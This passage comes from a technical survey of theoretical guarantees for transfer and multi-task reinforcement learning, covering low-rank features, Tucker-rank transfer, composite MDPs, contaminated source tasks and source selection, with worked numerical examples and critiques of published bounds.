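This definition is flawed as written because it may count different data for each map. Suppose the data consist of images A and B in equal shares, and image X is missing. The true map gives X the features of B, and another candidate gives it the features of A. The two maps agree on A and B, so both fit the data perfectly, and a learner that picks the wrong one is completely wrong about X. Yet under either map, half of the data lie at distance zero from X, so the formula gives an error of zero there. Counting only data that are near $(s,a)$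 under every candidate repairs the proof and makes the density at X zero, as it should be. But if the class of maps is very flexible, hardly anything except copies of the same image will count as near.

### How much the other tasks help

Bose and colleagues write that exploration in some tasks can balance out a failure to explore in others. This is true only to a limited extent, because the effective density is the density of the least covered task. Substituting the rule for the radii into Theorem 1 gives

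$$\epsilon(s,a)=2\alpha_{\max}\sqrt{K\,d\,\textstyle\sum_k\nu_k} .$$

A task with plenty of data at $(s,a)$ needs almost no radius, which allows a larger radius for a task with little data there. But that second task still has to make up for the missing data with its own data from further away.

The table gives the result for $K=5$, $d=10$, $L=100$, $\alpha_{\max}=1$ and $n=10^8$. A task is well covered if 10% of its data have exactly the features of $(s,a)$. It is thinly covered if none of its data have exactly those features, but a fraction $10\nu$ have features within distance $\nu$ of them for every small $\nu$.

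| Data at $(s,a)$ in the five source tasks | Effective density | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| All well covered | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Four well covered, one thinly covered | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| All thinly covered | 0.00045 | 0.21 |
| Four well covered, one with no data within 0.01 | at most 0.00001 | at least 1.4 |

One thinly covered task raises the bound tenfold, and four well-covered tasks reduce it only from 0.21 to 0.14. The bound in the last row is meaningless, because no error of this kind can exceed 1. This happens even if the target doesn't depend on the poorly covered task, because the proof applies $\alpha_{\max}$ to every source task.

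The theorem shows that a gap in the data spoils the estimate only at the states and actions it affects, whereas a bound that divides by $\kappa$ fails at every state and action.

A learner could rely more on the other tasks by applying CPPO's approach for a single task to all the source tasks together, keeping every combination of features and heads that fits all the records. In the hospital example, these combinations would all predict 25% for the untried treatment, so the learner would have no reason to penalise it. However, the learner would have to search an even larger set of models than CPPO does.

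### Steering the target policy away from gaps

The target learner has $T$ recorded episodes and the frozen features $\hat\phi$. It works backwards from the last step, as LSVI-UCB does, but at step $h$ it subtracts the penalty

$$H(\beta+\epsilon_h)\sqrt{\hat\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\hat\phi(s,a)}+H\epsilon(s,a),\qquad \Lambda_h=\frac1T\Big(I+\sum_{\text{target data}}\hat\phi\hat\phi^\top\Big).$$

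Here $\beta$ is of order $d/\sqrt T$, the usual cost of fitting a head, and $\epsilon_h$ is the root mean square of $\epsilon(s,a)$ over the target's own data. Theorem 2 bounds the loss of the resulting policy by

$$2H\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\Big[\epsilon(s_h,a_h)+(\beta+\epsilon_h)\sqrt{\hat\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\hat\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy in the target. The bound depends on three kinds of coverage.

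- **Source data on the target's best policy.** The term $\epsilon(s_h,a_h)$ is small if every source task has data near the states and actions that $\pi^\star$ visits.
- **Source data on the target's own data.** If the features are wrong at the points where the learner fits its head, the head is wrong too, even for states where the features are good. This is the role of $\epsilon_h$.
- **Target data on the target's best policy.** The square root is large if $\pi^\star$ uses feature directions that are rare in the target records.

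The second kind is easy to overlook. If the target records include many patients of a type that one source hospital never saw, they can make the regression inaccurate, even if the best policy never leads to such a patient. The theorem doesn't provide a remedy, but a learner could give these records less weight.

With $d=H=10$, target data that cover all feature directions equally, and the same $\epsilon$ everywhere, the two source terms come to about $830\,\epsilon$. To keep them below 1 when the maximum possible reward is 10, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.001, less than a tenth of the best value in the table.

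### The price in source data

Bose and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough if there are no gaps. They assume that in each source task the features of the recorded data have a density of at least $\psi$ everywhere in the unit ball, under every candidate map. Reducing the error to $\epsilon$ then takes a number of episodes per source task that grows as $\epsilon^{-4d}$. They describe this as polynomial in the covering number of the feature space (the number of small balls needed to cover it), which is itself exponential in $d$. With ten features ($d = 10$), halving the error takes about $10^{12}$ times as much source data. The target task needs only a number of episodes polynomial in $d$.

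Their corollary multiplies the source rate $n^{-1/(4d)}$ by the target rate $T^{-1/2}$, which would mean that unlimited source data remove the need for target data. But their proof gives the sum of the two rates, so neither kind of data can replace the other.

The amount of data required is exponential because the data must fill a whole ball. A block process doesn't require this, because its true features take only $d$ different values. Such features violate the density assumption, so the corollary does not apply to block processes. The exponential requirement may therefore be due more to the density assumption than to offline transfer in general.

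### A test on short combination locks

The experiment uses the same setup as the earlier combination-lock test with shared observations, but with only five steps and five actions. Bose and colleagues collected the data with exploratory policies and compared four learners that used the same features. The table shows the average reward over 50 runs, where 1 means the learner opened the lock every time. The three offline learners had 150, 200 or 250 target episodes.

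| Target learner | 500 source episodes per task | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Penalty for scarce target data only | 0.74 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Penalty for uncertain features as well | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Online, with an exploration bonus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

The online learner could play up to 50,000 target episodes. With 1,500 source episodes per task it needed only 572 of them, but with 500 source episodes per task it ended at 0.05, the average return of an agent that always falls into the bad state and gets only the lure. The learner's bonus is computed as if the learned features were correct, so the learner cannot discover that they are wrong. Because the features are frozen, more target episodes do not improve them. Bose and colleagues suggest studying a learner that uses online access to the target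 to reduce this error.

The results show that a penalty for uncertain features helps when source data are scarce. The experiment does not test whether data from one task can fill gaps in another's, because it used exploratory policies to collect data in every source task and did not deliberately leave gaps.

### Offline transfer since 2025

Recent guarantees mostly do not allow gaps in the data. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, analyse an algorithm that fits the $Q$ functions of all source tasks by regression on shared features, without modelling transitions. They assume only that the optimal $Q$ functions are linear in these features, which is weaker than assuming a shared low-rank model. However, they require the data to cover the raw states and actions that any policy could visit.

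A lower bound helps explain why this line of work makes such strong assumptions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, presents a case in which the data cover all feature directions and learning still takes on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples. With $d=10$, that is about ten million samples for $H=10$ and about $3\times10^{17}$ for $H=25$. One reason is that the regression target at one step, which contains the estimated value of the next state, need not be linear in the features. In a low-rank process with the true features, the target is always linear.

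Kausthubh and Bharadwaj's theorem for a new task includes a term for the error caused by the learned features but doesn't bound it. The theorem assumes neither diverse source tasks nor a span condition, so it doesn't establish when the features transfer. As printed, their bound for the source tasks contains the size of the model class where one would expect its logarithm.

Luo, Gan and Cong (2026), in *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning*, do not learn features at all. They describe every $Q$ function by $q$ coefficients on fixed basis functions, and they fit the source and target tasks together. A penalty on the sum of absolute differences keeps the target's coefficients close to a weighted average of the source tasks' coefficients. If the two differ in only $s$ places and source data are plentiful, the statistical error is of order

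$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{n_{\text{all}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{s\log q}{n_0}},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of target transitions per iteration and $n_{\text{all}}$ includes the source transitions. With $q=1000$, $s=10$, $n_0=10{,}000$ and $n_{\text{all}}=10^6$, this is about 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the target data alone. A small difference from the average thus takes the place of the span condition. But the theorem requires well-conditioned data in every task and a minimum density at every state, so one unvisited region in one source task violates its assumptions.

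*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) allows the target data to lack some actions. Its theorem divides the lost reward into the error in the estimated $Q$ function, the loss from the pessimism penalty, and a coverage gap, which arises because the agent considers only actions that the target data support. Source data can improve the estimate of $Q$ but cannot shrink the coverage gap, which depends only on the target process and the set of supported actions.

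## Source tasks that do not share one feature map

The guarantees for low-rank processes covered so far assume that all tasks share one feature map and differ only in their heads. *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (2024), by Tyler Sam, Yudong Chen and Christina Lee Yu, allows each source task to have its own features. It requires only that the target's features lie in the combined span of the source tasks' features.

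Suppose patients fall into three groups. At source hospital 1, groups 1 and 2 respond alike to every drug, so one feature marks groups 1 and 2 and another marks group 3. At source hospital 2, groups 2 and 3 respond alike, so one feature marks group 1 and another marks groups 2 and 3. At the target hospital, groups 1 and 3 respond alike and group 2 differs. Neither source hospital's features can single out group 2 on their own, but subtracting hospital 2's feature for group 1 from hospital 1's feature for groups 1 and 2 does. In the combination locks, too, a single source task merged states that the target had to keep apart.

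The target's responses may be entirely new. The span condition of Agarwal and colleagues would also require the target's transition probabilities to be a combination of the source hospitals' probabilities, which is generally not the case with three groups and two hospitals.

### Compressing the state, the action or the next state

Sam, Chen and Yu treat the transition probabilities at one step of the episode as an $S\times S\times A$ table, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions. The three axes are the next state, the current state and the action. The table's Tucker rank is a list of three numbers, one per axis. Each number is the rank of the matrix that has a row for each value on that axis and a column for each combination of values on the other two. If the number equals the length of the axis, $S$ or $A$, that axis is not compressed.

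The meaning is easiest to see when the compressed axis has rank one.

- **Rank $(S,S,1)$ compresses the action.** The probabilities have the form $G(a)\,U(s',s)$. They must sum to one over $s'$ for every action, so $G$ is constant and the action has no effect.
- **Rank $(S,1,A)$ compresses the current state.** By the same argument, the next state depends only on the action.
- **Rank $(1,S,A)$ compresses the next state.** The next state comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the agent does.

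With rank $d$ in place of one, the compressed variable still matters, but only through $d$ numbers. For $(S,d,A)$,

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d F_i(s)\,U_i(s',a).$$

In the hospital example, $F_i(s)$ marks the patient's group and $U_i$ gives that group's response to each drug. If the reward has the same form, with weights $\theta_i(a)$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d F_i(s)\Big[\theta_i(a)+\sum_{s'}U_i(s',a)V(s')\Big].$$

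The $Q$ values form a matrix of rank $d$ with a row for each state and a column for each action. A learner that knows $F$ fits $d$ weights per action. With rank $(S,S,d)$, the learner instead has features of the action and fits $d$ weights per state.

Rank $(d,S,A)$ is the low-rank Markov decision process of the earlier sections, where $Q$ is linear in $\phi(s,a)$ but its state-by-action matrix can have full rank. Sam, Chen and Yu (2022), in *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a low-rank Markov decision process is easy to confuse with a low-rank $Q$ matrix. Rank $(d,d,d)$ compresses all three dimensions, so $Q(s,a)$ is a weighted sum of $d^2$ products, each of a state feature and an action feature.

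### The transfer-ability coefficient

In the $(S,d,A)$ setting, the span condition says that coefficients $B$ exist with

$$F^{\text{target}}_i(s)=\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{j=1}^d B_{i,k,j}\,F_{k,j}(s)\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

The other settings apply the same condition to the features of actions or of state-action pairs. Several choices of $B$ may satisfy it. With all the features on a common scale, the transfer-ability coefficient $\alpha$ is the size of the largest coefficient under the choice that makes this size smallest. If all $K$ source tasks have the target's features, the learner can average the source features, and $\alpha$ is $1/K$.

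$\alpha$ is large when the source features are nearly identical and the target needs the small difference between them. Take four states and the perpendicular patterns $f=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $g=(1,-1,1,-1)$. Suppose an action succeeds with the following probabilities.

| Task | Formula | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | $\tfrac12+\tfrac14f$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
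| Source 2 | $\tfrac12+\tfrac14(f+0.01g)$ | 0.7525 | 0.7475 | 0.2525 | 0.2475 |
| Target | $\tfrac12+\tfrac14g$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The target pattern $g$ is 100 times the difference between the two source patterns, so $\alpha=100$. To tell state 1 from state 2, the learner must detect a difference of 0.005 in source task 2. After 15,000 draws from each state, the noise in the comparison is still as large as that difference. In the target, the two states differ by 0.5, and the noise shrinks to that size after one or two draws. Pre-training therefore needs $\alpha^2$, or 10,000, times as many draws as telling the states apart directly in the target. With too few source draws, the learned sign of $g$ at each state is close to random, and features built on it are useless.

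The same difficulty arose in regression with the two nearly parallel heads, because the labels carried little information about one of the features. Here, each source task determines its own features well, and the difficulty comes from subtracting them.

### Reading features off the $Q$ matrix

The algorithm estimates the features of each source task separately, puts them side by side, and uses them in an optimistic linear method like LSVI-UCB on the target. In the source phase it uses Low Rank Empirical Value Iteration (LR-EVI), which Sam and colleagues analyse in their 2022 paper. LR-EVI works backwards through the episode. At each step, it estimates only some entries of the $Q$ matrix with a simulator and uses the matrix's low rank to fill in the rest. In a matrix of rank one, for instance, if $Q(s_1,a_1)=2$, $Q(s_1,a_2)=4$ and $Q(s_2,a_1)=3$, then $Q(s_2,a_2)$ must be $3\cdot4/2=6$. For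 rank $d$, the learner samples a few complete rows and columns, which together must span the matrix. An earlier version of the method needed suitable rows and columns to be specified in advance, but Sam and colleagues prove that a random choice is enough under standard regularity conditions.

The factors of the completed matrix are the features, so a feature that does not affect $Q$ is lost, even if it affects the transitions. For example, if two groups of patients move to different next states that are equally valuable, their rows in $Q$ are identical. Assumption 3 of the 2024 paper is meant to make the source features learnable. It requires all of each source task's features to be clearly visible in its $Q$, however many other tasks there are. The span condition instead concerns the tasks jointly.

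Completing the matrix is also riskier in a long episode than in ordinary statistics, because errors at one step enter the next step's estimates. The 2022 paper constructs processes in which the optimal $Q$ matrix has low rank at every step, yet a learner that estimates $Q$ from a subset of its entries needs a number of samples exponential in $H$. The Tucker condition prevents this because it makes the Bellman backup of every value function low-rank, including the backup of a slightly wrong estimate. Under that condition LR-EVI needs about

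$$\frac{d^3(S+A)H^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, compared with $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learning the whole table in a process whose rules are the same at every step. The saving takes a large problem to appear. With $d=5$ and $H=10$, the low-rank bound is the smaller one only if there are more than 12,500 states and also more than 12,500 actions.

### Source samples and target regret

How much source data does transfer need? If each learned source feature is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a combination of $dK$ of them with coefficients up to $\alpha$ is off by at most $dK\alpha\varepsilon$. That has to be about $1/\sqrt T$ if the error is not to dominate the regret over $T$ target episodes. Putting the required $\varepsilon$ into LR-EVI's bound, and treating its error in $Q$ as an error in the features, gives a source cost per task of order

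$$\alpha^2K^2(S+A)\,T,$$

apart from powers of $d$ and $H$. This applies to the settings in which the $Q$ matrix has low rank. In the $(d,S,A)$ setting it may not, so the learner has to recover $\phi(s,a)$ from the transitions themselves. It knows nothing about a pair it has never queried, and the cost grows at least with $SA$.

Regret in the target task depends on how many weights the learner still has to fit. The last column of the table assumes $d=5$, $K=4$, $S=10{,}000$ and $A=100$.

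| Tucker rank | Features of | Source samples grow with | Dropped from the target bound | Weights per step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(S,S,d)$ | actions | $S+A$ | $A$ | $dKS$ | 200,000 |
| $(S,d,A)$ | states | $S+A$ | $S$ | $dKA$ | 2,000 |
| $(d,S,A)$ | state-action pairs | $SA$ | $SA$ | $dK$ | 20 |
| $(d,d,d)$ | states and actions | $S+A$ | $SA$ | $(dK)^2$ | 400 |
| No transfer | none | | nothing | $SA$ | 1,000,000 |

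In every setting the target regret grows as $\sqrt T$, multiplied by a factor that grows at least as the square root of the number of weights. Compressing only the action helps little in this example, because there are just 100 actions and the learner already has 20 features for each. For the two settings that remove both $S$ and $A$, the standard LSVI-UCB bound gives regret of order $H^2(dK)^{1.5}\sqrt T$ for $(d,S,A)$ and $H^2(dK)^3\sqrt T$ for $(d,d,d)$. With the true $d$ features, the $(d,S,A)$ bound would be $H^2d^{1.5}\sqrt T$, eight times smaller for four source tasks.

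### Why $\alpha^2$ is the right power

The four-state example suggests that the number of source samples must grow with $\alpha^2$ for transfer to work, whatever the algorithm, and Sam, Chen and Yu prove this with lower bounds. The argument behind such bounds compares two problems that differ only in the sign of $g$. The probabilities in their source tasks differ by amounts proportional to $1/\alpha$, so an algorithm needs on the order of $\alpha^2$ samples to tell the problems apart. With fewer samples, it cannot choose features that suit both targets.

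Their upper bounds match this power in every setting except the fully factored one, $(d,d,d)$. The mismatch there may come from the analysis, since the error in a product of two slightly inaccurate features is roughly the sum of their errors, and this sum is proportional to $\alpha$. The published abstract claims optimality only with respect to $\alpha$, so the powers of $K$, $d$ and $H$ may all be improvable.

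The paper restates the earlier bound of Agarwal and colleagues as growing with $\alpha^5$. Three of the five powers come from the $\alpha_{\max}^3$ in their source bound, and the other two come from using $\bar\alpha^2$ times as many target episodes to keep the average loss fixed. For the corridor that is dark 50 times as often in the target as in the source, $\alpha^5$ is about 300 million, whereas $\alpha^2$ is 2,500. With the looser accuracy $\varepsilon=\bar\alpha\sqrt{d/T}$, the bound grows with $\alpha^3$ instead.

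The cube and the square are only loosely comparable, because the two papers define $\alpha$ differently. Agarwal and colleagues write the target's next-state probabilities as a combination of the source tasks' and take the largest weight. Sam, Chen and Yu write the target's features as a combination of source features and leave the target's head free. In the dark corridor the source and the target have the same features, so the newer coefficient is 1, while $\alpha_{\max}$ is 50. The rarity of the dark image doesn't affect the newer method because it queries every state and action directly, which takes at least $SA$ samples.

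### What it costs to drop the common map

Each source task adds $d$ features, even if they repeat those of other tasks. An appendix to the 2024 paper reduces the number by thresholding, which discards directions in which the combined features barely vary. If all the source tasks share their features, this reduces the total from $dK$ to about $d$. Thresholding works badly when $\alpha$ is large. In the four-state example, the combined patterns have singular values of 2.83 and 0.014, and the target needs the direction with the smaller value, so a threshold that removes noise may also remove $g$.

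LR-EVI's bound depends on the number of states $S$, while the earlier bounds contain only $\log|\Phi|$. But $\log|\Phi|$ is also proportional to $S$ if $\Phi$ contains every way of sorting the states into groups. The earlier theorems give smaller bounds only when a much smaller class is known to contain the true features. LR-EVI has a larger bound in that case, but needs no candidate class and no search for the best-fitting model, which is a non-convex problem for neural networks.

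The learner still needs simulators for the source tasks because it chooses which states and actions to query. The shared feature map was therefore not why the earlier theorem required generative access.

### One source task and an unknown linear map

A different way to relate two feature maps is to look for the map between them. Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, study one source and one target with the same hidden states, actions and rewards but different observations, for instance because a robot has new sensors. They assume that an undo map $U$ turns target features into source features,

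$$\phi_{\text{source}}=U\,\phi_{\text{target}}$$

in the linear case. This runs in the opposite direction from the span condition, so the target may contain extra features that the source lacks. The agent knows the source task completely and receives no rewards in the target.

The LUMOS algorithm plays a random sequence of actions in the target without reacting to what it observes. The same sequence produces the same distribution of hidden states in both tasks, so the right map must make the target's feature statistics match the source's at every step. LUMOS compares averages and higher moments, adjusts $U$, and repeats. It then runs the source policy on the translated observations.

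For the theorem, Mahajan and colleagues assume that the source's optimal $Q$ function is linear in its features and that $U$ is linear with rows of bounded length, a condition that works much like a bound on $\alpha$. Matching averages is then an ordinary regression with the target's features as inputs. They prove that this takes fewer target samples than learning from scratch. In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, with changes such as shifted colours, rotated coordinates or camera images in place of sensor readings, LUMOS often came close to the best achievable reward with a tenth of the target samples. Those comparisons do not count the source data.

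The regression can determine $U$ only in directions that the average features span. In the two-colour example, with red as the source task and blue as the target, the agent starts at either position with equal probability, and any fixed action then takes it to either room with equal probability. Swapping the labels of the blue images doesn't change these statistics, so LUMOS cannot distinguish the swapped map from the true one. If it picks the swapped map, the source policy goes right at position 1 and left at position 2 and never reaches the rewarding room. In this example, a single episode with reward feedback would reveal the error.

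## Tasks that share only part of their dynamics or rewards

Most transfer theorems so far require the source features to express everything about the target. A single exception can violate this requirement. Suppose a robot moves to a building with the same floor plan, except that one door is locked. Nearly everything it has learned still holds, but no combination of source tasks with the door open produces a locked one. *Transfer Q-Learning with Composite MDP Structures* (Chai, Chen and Yang, 2025), the published version of *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, allows a limited number of such exceptions.

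### A shared core with a few exceptions

The agent knows a vector $x(s,a)$ of $D$ raw features for each state and action, and a vector $x'(s')$ of $D$ raw features for each next state. In a composite Markov decision process, the transition probabilities of the two tasks are

$$P_{\text{source}}=x(s,a)^\top(L+E_0)\,x'(s'),\qquad P_{\text{target}}=x(s,a)^\top(L+E_1)\,x'(s').$$

The matrix $L$ has rank $d$ and is the same in both tasks, so it compresses the raw features to a shared representation of $d$ numbers. The exceptions are in $E_0$ and $E_1$, which each have at most $b$ non-zero entries and differ from each other in at most $e$ places. With one-hot raw features, $L+E$ is the table of transition probabilities. Walking into the door used to take the robot to the next room and now leaves it where it is, so two entries change for each side of the door.

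In a low-rank process, the agent must learn a new head for the target. Here $L$ also fixes most of the head, so the agent has only $e$ numbers left to learn. One source task is therefore enough, and the theorem does not require task diversity.

The algorithm, UCB-TQL, works as follows.

1. It fits $L$ and $E_0$ to $N$ source episodes by least squares, with limits on the rank and on the number of exceptions.
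2. Before each target episode, it fits a correction with at most $e$ non-zero entries to whatever the source model fails to explain in the target data.
3. It plans with the most favourable model that is consistent with both fits, and plays the resulting policy.

Learning the target task from scratch gives regret of order $\sqrt{(d+b)H^5T}$, and transfer reduces this to $\sqrt{eH^5T}$, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the raw features. The abstract of the transfer result assumes abundant source data, but a number of source episodes $N$ of order $(d+b)T$ is enough. With $d=5$, $b=20$, $e=2$, $H=10$ and $T=10^6$, these rates give a regret per episode of 1.6 from scratch and 0.45 with transfer, using 25 million source episodes.

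The conditions are stricter than the locked-door example suggests. Chai and colleagues limit $b$ to about $D/(4d^3)$, divided by further constants. With $D=10{,}000$ and $d=5$, that allows at most about 20 exceptions in a matrix of 100 million entries. They also require $L$ to be spread over many rows and columns. A matrix with a single non-zero entry is both rank one and sparse, so the learner could not tell whether it belongs to the low-rank part or the sparse part. Both conditions are for the source phase, since the target phase uses only the sum $L+E_0$.

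A harder condition to meet is that the target data must cover all $D$ raw directions, not just the $d$ learned ones. An episode contributes only $H$ feature vectors, so this takes at least $D/H$ episodes, and the example for which Chai and colleagues prove coverage takes on the order of $D$. This is hard to reconcile with their stated aim of handling problems where $D$ is much larger than the number of episodes. The example also requires that the starting states alone vary in every direction and that the action change the raw features only slightly.

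The claim that regret does not depend on $D$ also relies on how the features are scaled. If $x$ has length at most 1, as one-hot features do, the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix is at most $H/D$. The proof divides by this eigenvalue, so the bound grows by a factor of at least $D/H$. Dense features whose entries are all about 1 avoid this problem, but for them the printed proof drops a factor of $\sqrt e$, where $e$ is the number of exceptions. The steps give $e\sqrt{H^5T}$ because $e$ enters once in the error of the fitted correction and again when that error becomes an error in the predicted value.

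Later work changes how the tasks may differ. *Transfer Denoising of Low-Rank Plus Sparse Matrices under Ambient and Rank Growth* (2026) studies targets that add new latent directions as well as exceptions, but in matrix estimation rather than control. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) assumes no structure on the transitions. It reweights the source data so that their Bellman targets match those of the target task, apart from a difference in the one-step reward. The agent then needs target data only to learn this difference, and the regret depends on how complex the difference is.

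### When only the rewards differ

The problem is much easier if all tasks have the same transitions. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) studies $K$ such tasks. The agent knows $D$ features in which both transitions and rewards are linear, and the only unknown that differs between tasks is the vector $\theta_k$ of reward weights. The matrix of these vectors has rank $d$ at every step.

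Because the tasks share the same dynamics, one reward-free exploration phase serves all of them. The agent has no feature map to identify, and the source tasks always overlap. The remaining problem is the low-rank regression from the linear bandit section, except that the agent can't choose feature vectors freely and must find a policy that covers them. It plays this policy in each task, roughly estimates each $\theta_k$, takes the top $d$ singular vectors of the matrix of estimates, and refits $d$ weights per task.

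If the estimated subspace is within $\delta$ of the true one, the total regret over $T$ episodes of each task is of order

$$KTH\sqrt D\,\delta .$$

This grows linearly with $T$, so regret of order $\sqrt T$ would require $\delta$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. The proof also assumes the plans from the exploration phase are exact.

The number of episodes per task is of order $d(K+D)D^2/(\delta\sigma_{\min})^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the reward matrix. The reward weights have length at most $\sqrt D$, which limits $\sigma_{\min}$. Even in the best case, with $D=K=100$, $d=2$ and $H=10$, a loss of about 1 per episode takes 8 million episodes per task. But the rewards in this model contain no noise, so each observation is an exact linear equation in 100 unknowns, and a few hundred varied episodes determine $\theta_k$ without any sharing. The theorem shows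 that low-rank estimation still works under the uneven feature distributions of a Markov decision process, but it doesn't show that sharing saves data.

Luo and colleagues' offline method also covers tasks with common transitions. It measures the difference between tasks by how large the differences in their coefficients are, as well as how many there are. In the offline section's example, where ten coefficients differ, the correction term is about 0.08. If the absolute differences add up to 0.01, the term is at most of order 0.01. In the guarantee for UCB-TQL, a tiny difference adds as much as a large one.

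### Features that are only approximately right

In practice even the shared part will rarely match exactly. For a one-step problem the damage is easy to bound. Lu, Yue and colleagues show that features which predict every reward to within $\varepsilon$ add at most $2\varepsilon$ to the regret per round, because the agent may overrate the action it picks by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$. With many steps the errors also distort exploration, which is where the term $\zeta dH^2T$ in the linear theory comes from. (RepTransfer gets by with errors that are small on average.)

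Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, call a process $\zeta$-approximately low-rank if $d$ features give the probability density of every next state to within $\zeta$. They prove that this holds if the densities are bounded, have more derivatives than the state has dimensions, and fade out smoothly at the edge of a bounded state space. Because a smooth density is a sum of waves, they draw random wave frequencies, use the height of each wave at $s'$ as the next-state features, and use its average height over the states that follow $(s,a)$ as $\phi(s,a)$. This construction needs on the order of $\zeta^{-2}$ features, with constants that depend on the state space.

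That rate is too slow for the existing theory. With $d=\zeta^{-2}$, the misspecification term $\zeta dH^2T$ becomes $H^2T/\zeta$, which increases as the approximation improves and always exceeds $HT$, the most an agent can lose. Even a bound that scaled with $\zeta\sqrt d$ would not shrink, because $\zeta\sqrt d=1$. So smoothness may make a process approximately low-rank without making it provably easy to learn.

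Huang, Li and colleagues prove a guarantee only for exactly low-rank processes, where their algorithm, Opt-AC, needs about $H^5d^3A^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times the logarithm of the size of the model class. They write that the approximate case needs a separate confidence bound and analysis of how errors propagate, and they leave both to future work. Their experiments are mildly encouraging. Adding wave features to soft actor-critic, a standard deep learning method, raised the score on the simulated robot HalfCheetah from 4,994 to 6,152. On the Reacher arm, the same features lowered the score unless the agent also received an exploration bonus. Each score is an average of four runs.

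### Source tasks that do not belong

Sometimes a broken sensor or mislabelled data leaves a few source tasks unrelated to the representation that most of them share. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) studies this for linear regression. A fraction $\rho$ of the $K$ source tasks may contain arbitrary data. In each of the others, the coefficients lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace that may differ a little from task to task. The gap $h$ is the sine of the largest angle between any of these subspaces and a common one, and $h_0$ is the corresponding gap for the target task.

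The method fits each task alone, collects the coefficient vectors in a matrix, and keeps every singular direction that stands out from the noise. It doesn't try to identify the contaminated tasks, so it also keeps any strong directions specific to them. The target learner then has to estimate a few unnecessary weights, which is much less harmful than losing a direction it needs. A final step refits each task with a penalty for leaving the subspace, so a task that doesn't fit the subspace can still deviate from it.

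With coefficients of length 1, noise of variance 1 and $m$ target samples, the error in the target's coefficients is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac km}+h_0+h+\sqrt{\frac{dD}{(1-\rho)nK}}+\sqrt{\frac dn},\ \ \sqrt{\frac Dm}\right\},$$

where $k$ is at most $d$ plus the number of directions that the contaminated tasks use. If the tasks' deviations from the common subspace are lopsided, $h$ may carry a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. The last entry is the error of a learner that ignores the source tasks, so in this bound a bad set of source tasks can't do worse than waste effort.

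The bound improves on learning from the target data alone only when the tasks' subspaces are very close. With $D=100$, $d=5$, $K=100$, $n=1000$, $m=400$ and 20 contaminated tasks that use five directions between them, the bound gives an error of 0.31 if all the other subspaces coincide, compared with 0.5 from the target data alone. This advantage disappears if $h$ and $h_0$ are both 0.1, or angles of about six degrees. The theorem also requires more than about $D$ samples in every source task, which is enough to solve each one separately.

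In simulations with 80 raw dimensions and 100 tasks, the method beat separate regression with up to 80% of the tasks contaminated. An earlier spectral method, which shrinks unusually large coefficient vectors, learned a subspace that hurt performance once contamination passed about 10%. The clean tasks shared one subspace exactly, so the simulations did not test the effect of $h$.

### When the learner does not know which tasks are related

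Hanneke and Xu (2026) prove in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that a learner cannot always take in every available source task and use the data to identify the useful ones. Their setting is binary classification, with no Markov decision process or learned features. All tasks have the same best classifier, which is a stronger link than a shared representation. The tasks differ only in how informative their data are, and the learner doesn't know which tasks have more informative data.

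Suppose 1,000 sources supply 1,000 labels each for the same yes-or-no question. In one source the labels are correct 54.8% of the time, and in the rest they are coin tosses. Somebody who knows which source is good can take a majority vote there and almost certainly be right. Pooling all million labels doesn't work, because the good source contributes 48 extra correct labels and chance moves the total by about 500. Picking the most lopsided source is also unreliable, because two or three of the worthless ones will look just as lopsided by luck, in either direction. For examples of this type, Hanneke and Xu prove that if a learner who knows the good source errs with probability at most $\delta$, and there are more than $\delta^{-8}$ sources, any learner without that knowledge errs with probability at least about 15%.

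Now suppose the good source is right 80% of the time. It stands out clearly, but pooling still gives the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, and more often as worthless sources are added. A better method finds, for each source, all the classifiers that its data don't clearly rule out, then picks one that is on every source's list. Worthless sources don't rule out any classifiers, so adding them doesn't make the result worse.

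More data per source helps in this example, but not always. The main theorem shows that for any number $n$ of samples per source, there is a collection of sources in which every learner without outside knowledge converges more slowly than one that knows which sources are good. Pooling is nearly the best an uninformed learner can do in that collection, so neither pooling nor selecting sources is right in general.

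The theorem, however, needs a very large number of tasks. At a moderate level of label noise, it takes $n^n$ tasks with $n$ samples each, or ten billion tasks when $n = 10$, and a wrong answer then adds an excess error of only about one in ten thousand. When the number of tasks grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, pooling is close to optimal. The cases in between, which include every realistic one, remain open.

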